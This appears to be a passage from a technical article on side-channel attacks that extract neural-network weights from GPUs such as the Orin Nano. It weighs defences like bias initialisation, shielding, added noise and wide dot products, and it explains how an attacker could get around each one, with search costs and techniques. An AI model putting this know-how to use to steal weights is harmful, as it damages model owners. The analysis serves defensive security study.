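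If the bias lies between −5 and 5 like the weights, there are about 1.25 billion weight-bias pairs to test. At BarraCUDA's speed of six minutes for 35,330 candidates, this would take 147 days on one graphics card. The larger search also needs about twice as many traces to keep the same margin over chance correlations, which would double the time. At BarraCUDA's estimated computing prices, attacking a first layer with 32 kernels would cost roughly $30,000. That would stop a hobbyist but probably not a company that wants a valuable model.

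A coarse search could take much less work. The attacker might test a grid of widely spaced values for both numbers and refine only the best pairs, although a noisy signal could make the right region hard to find.

Once the attacker knows the pair, the defence no longer works. They can compute the first partial sum for any input, so the second again contains only one unknown weight. They also already have the bias, which they would otherwise have to recover at the end.

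The two lanes of an FP16 register weaken the defence further. If the code puts the whole bias in one lane, the other still starts at zero, and its weights are as exposed as before. Splitting the bias between the lanes would protect the start of both, but an attacker who solved one lane would learn the starting value of the other. The defence doesn't protect convolutions without a bias, like those in the original EfficientNet-B0.

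Bias initialisation doesn't suit the INT8 code on the Orin Nano, because the accumulator holds an integer and the bias is a 32-bit floating-point number. In principle, a developer could round the bias to an integer in the accumulator's units. With scale factors of 0.005 for the weights and 0.01 for the inputs, a bias of 0.37 would become 7,400. The attacker would then have to recover up to 40 unknown bits at the first step if that step contained a single weight, but every later step would be as easy as before.

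### Shielding, noise and physical access

A metal shield weakens the signal outside the device. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues say that shielding would solve the problem of leakage at a distance without masking or shuffling. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because the signal was already weak at one metre. Shielding is much less useful against someone who owns the device, because they can open it or measure the power supply.

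Adding noise slows the attack, but not very efficiently. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces needed, so BarraCUDA's 10 days of FP16 measurements would become 40. Extending them to ten years would take about 19 times as much noise, and generating it uses power that a small device may not have. Other programs that the GPU runs anyway could add noise without using extra power, but Horvath and colleagues point out that a large network can fill a small GPU completely, so the other programs have to wait until it finishes.

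A company can't follow Nvidia's advice to prevent physical access if it sells the device to the attacker. It also can't easily limit how much the attacker measures. Dubey and colleagues note that encryption systems usually replace their keys regularly, which caps the number of traces available for each key, whereas a network normally keeps the same weights.

### Wide dot products

An instruction that adds 4 or 16 products before writing the total can stop an attack that would work on one product at a time. Nvidia uses these instructions for speed, and any protection is a side effect. The instructions use no random numbers, so the same weights and inputs always give the same total. An attacker can reduce the number of unknowns by setting inputs to zero or holding them fixed, or can search more combinations as computers get faster.

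The protection also varies from layer to layer. TensorRT chooses implementations for speed, so a software update or a different GPU could change the number of weights per sum and unintentionally make the weights easier or harder to steal.

Brosch and colleagues consider masking unnecessary for a highly parallel version of their accelerator if the attacker can measure only its total power use, but they suggest masking where an attacker might measure just part of the chip.
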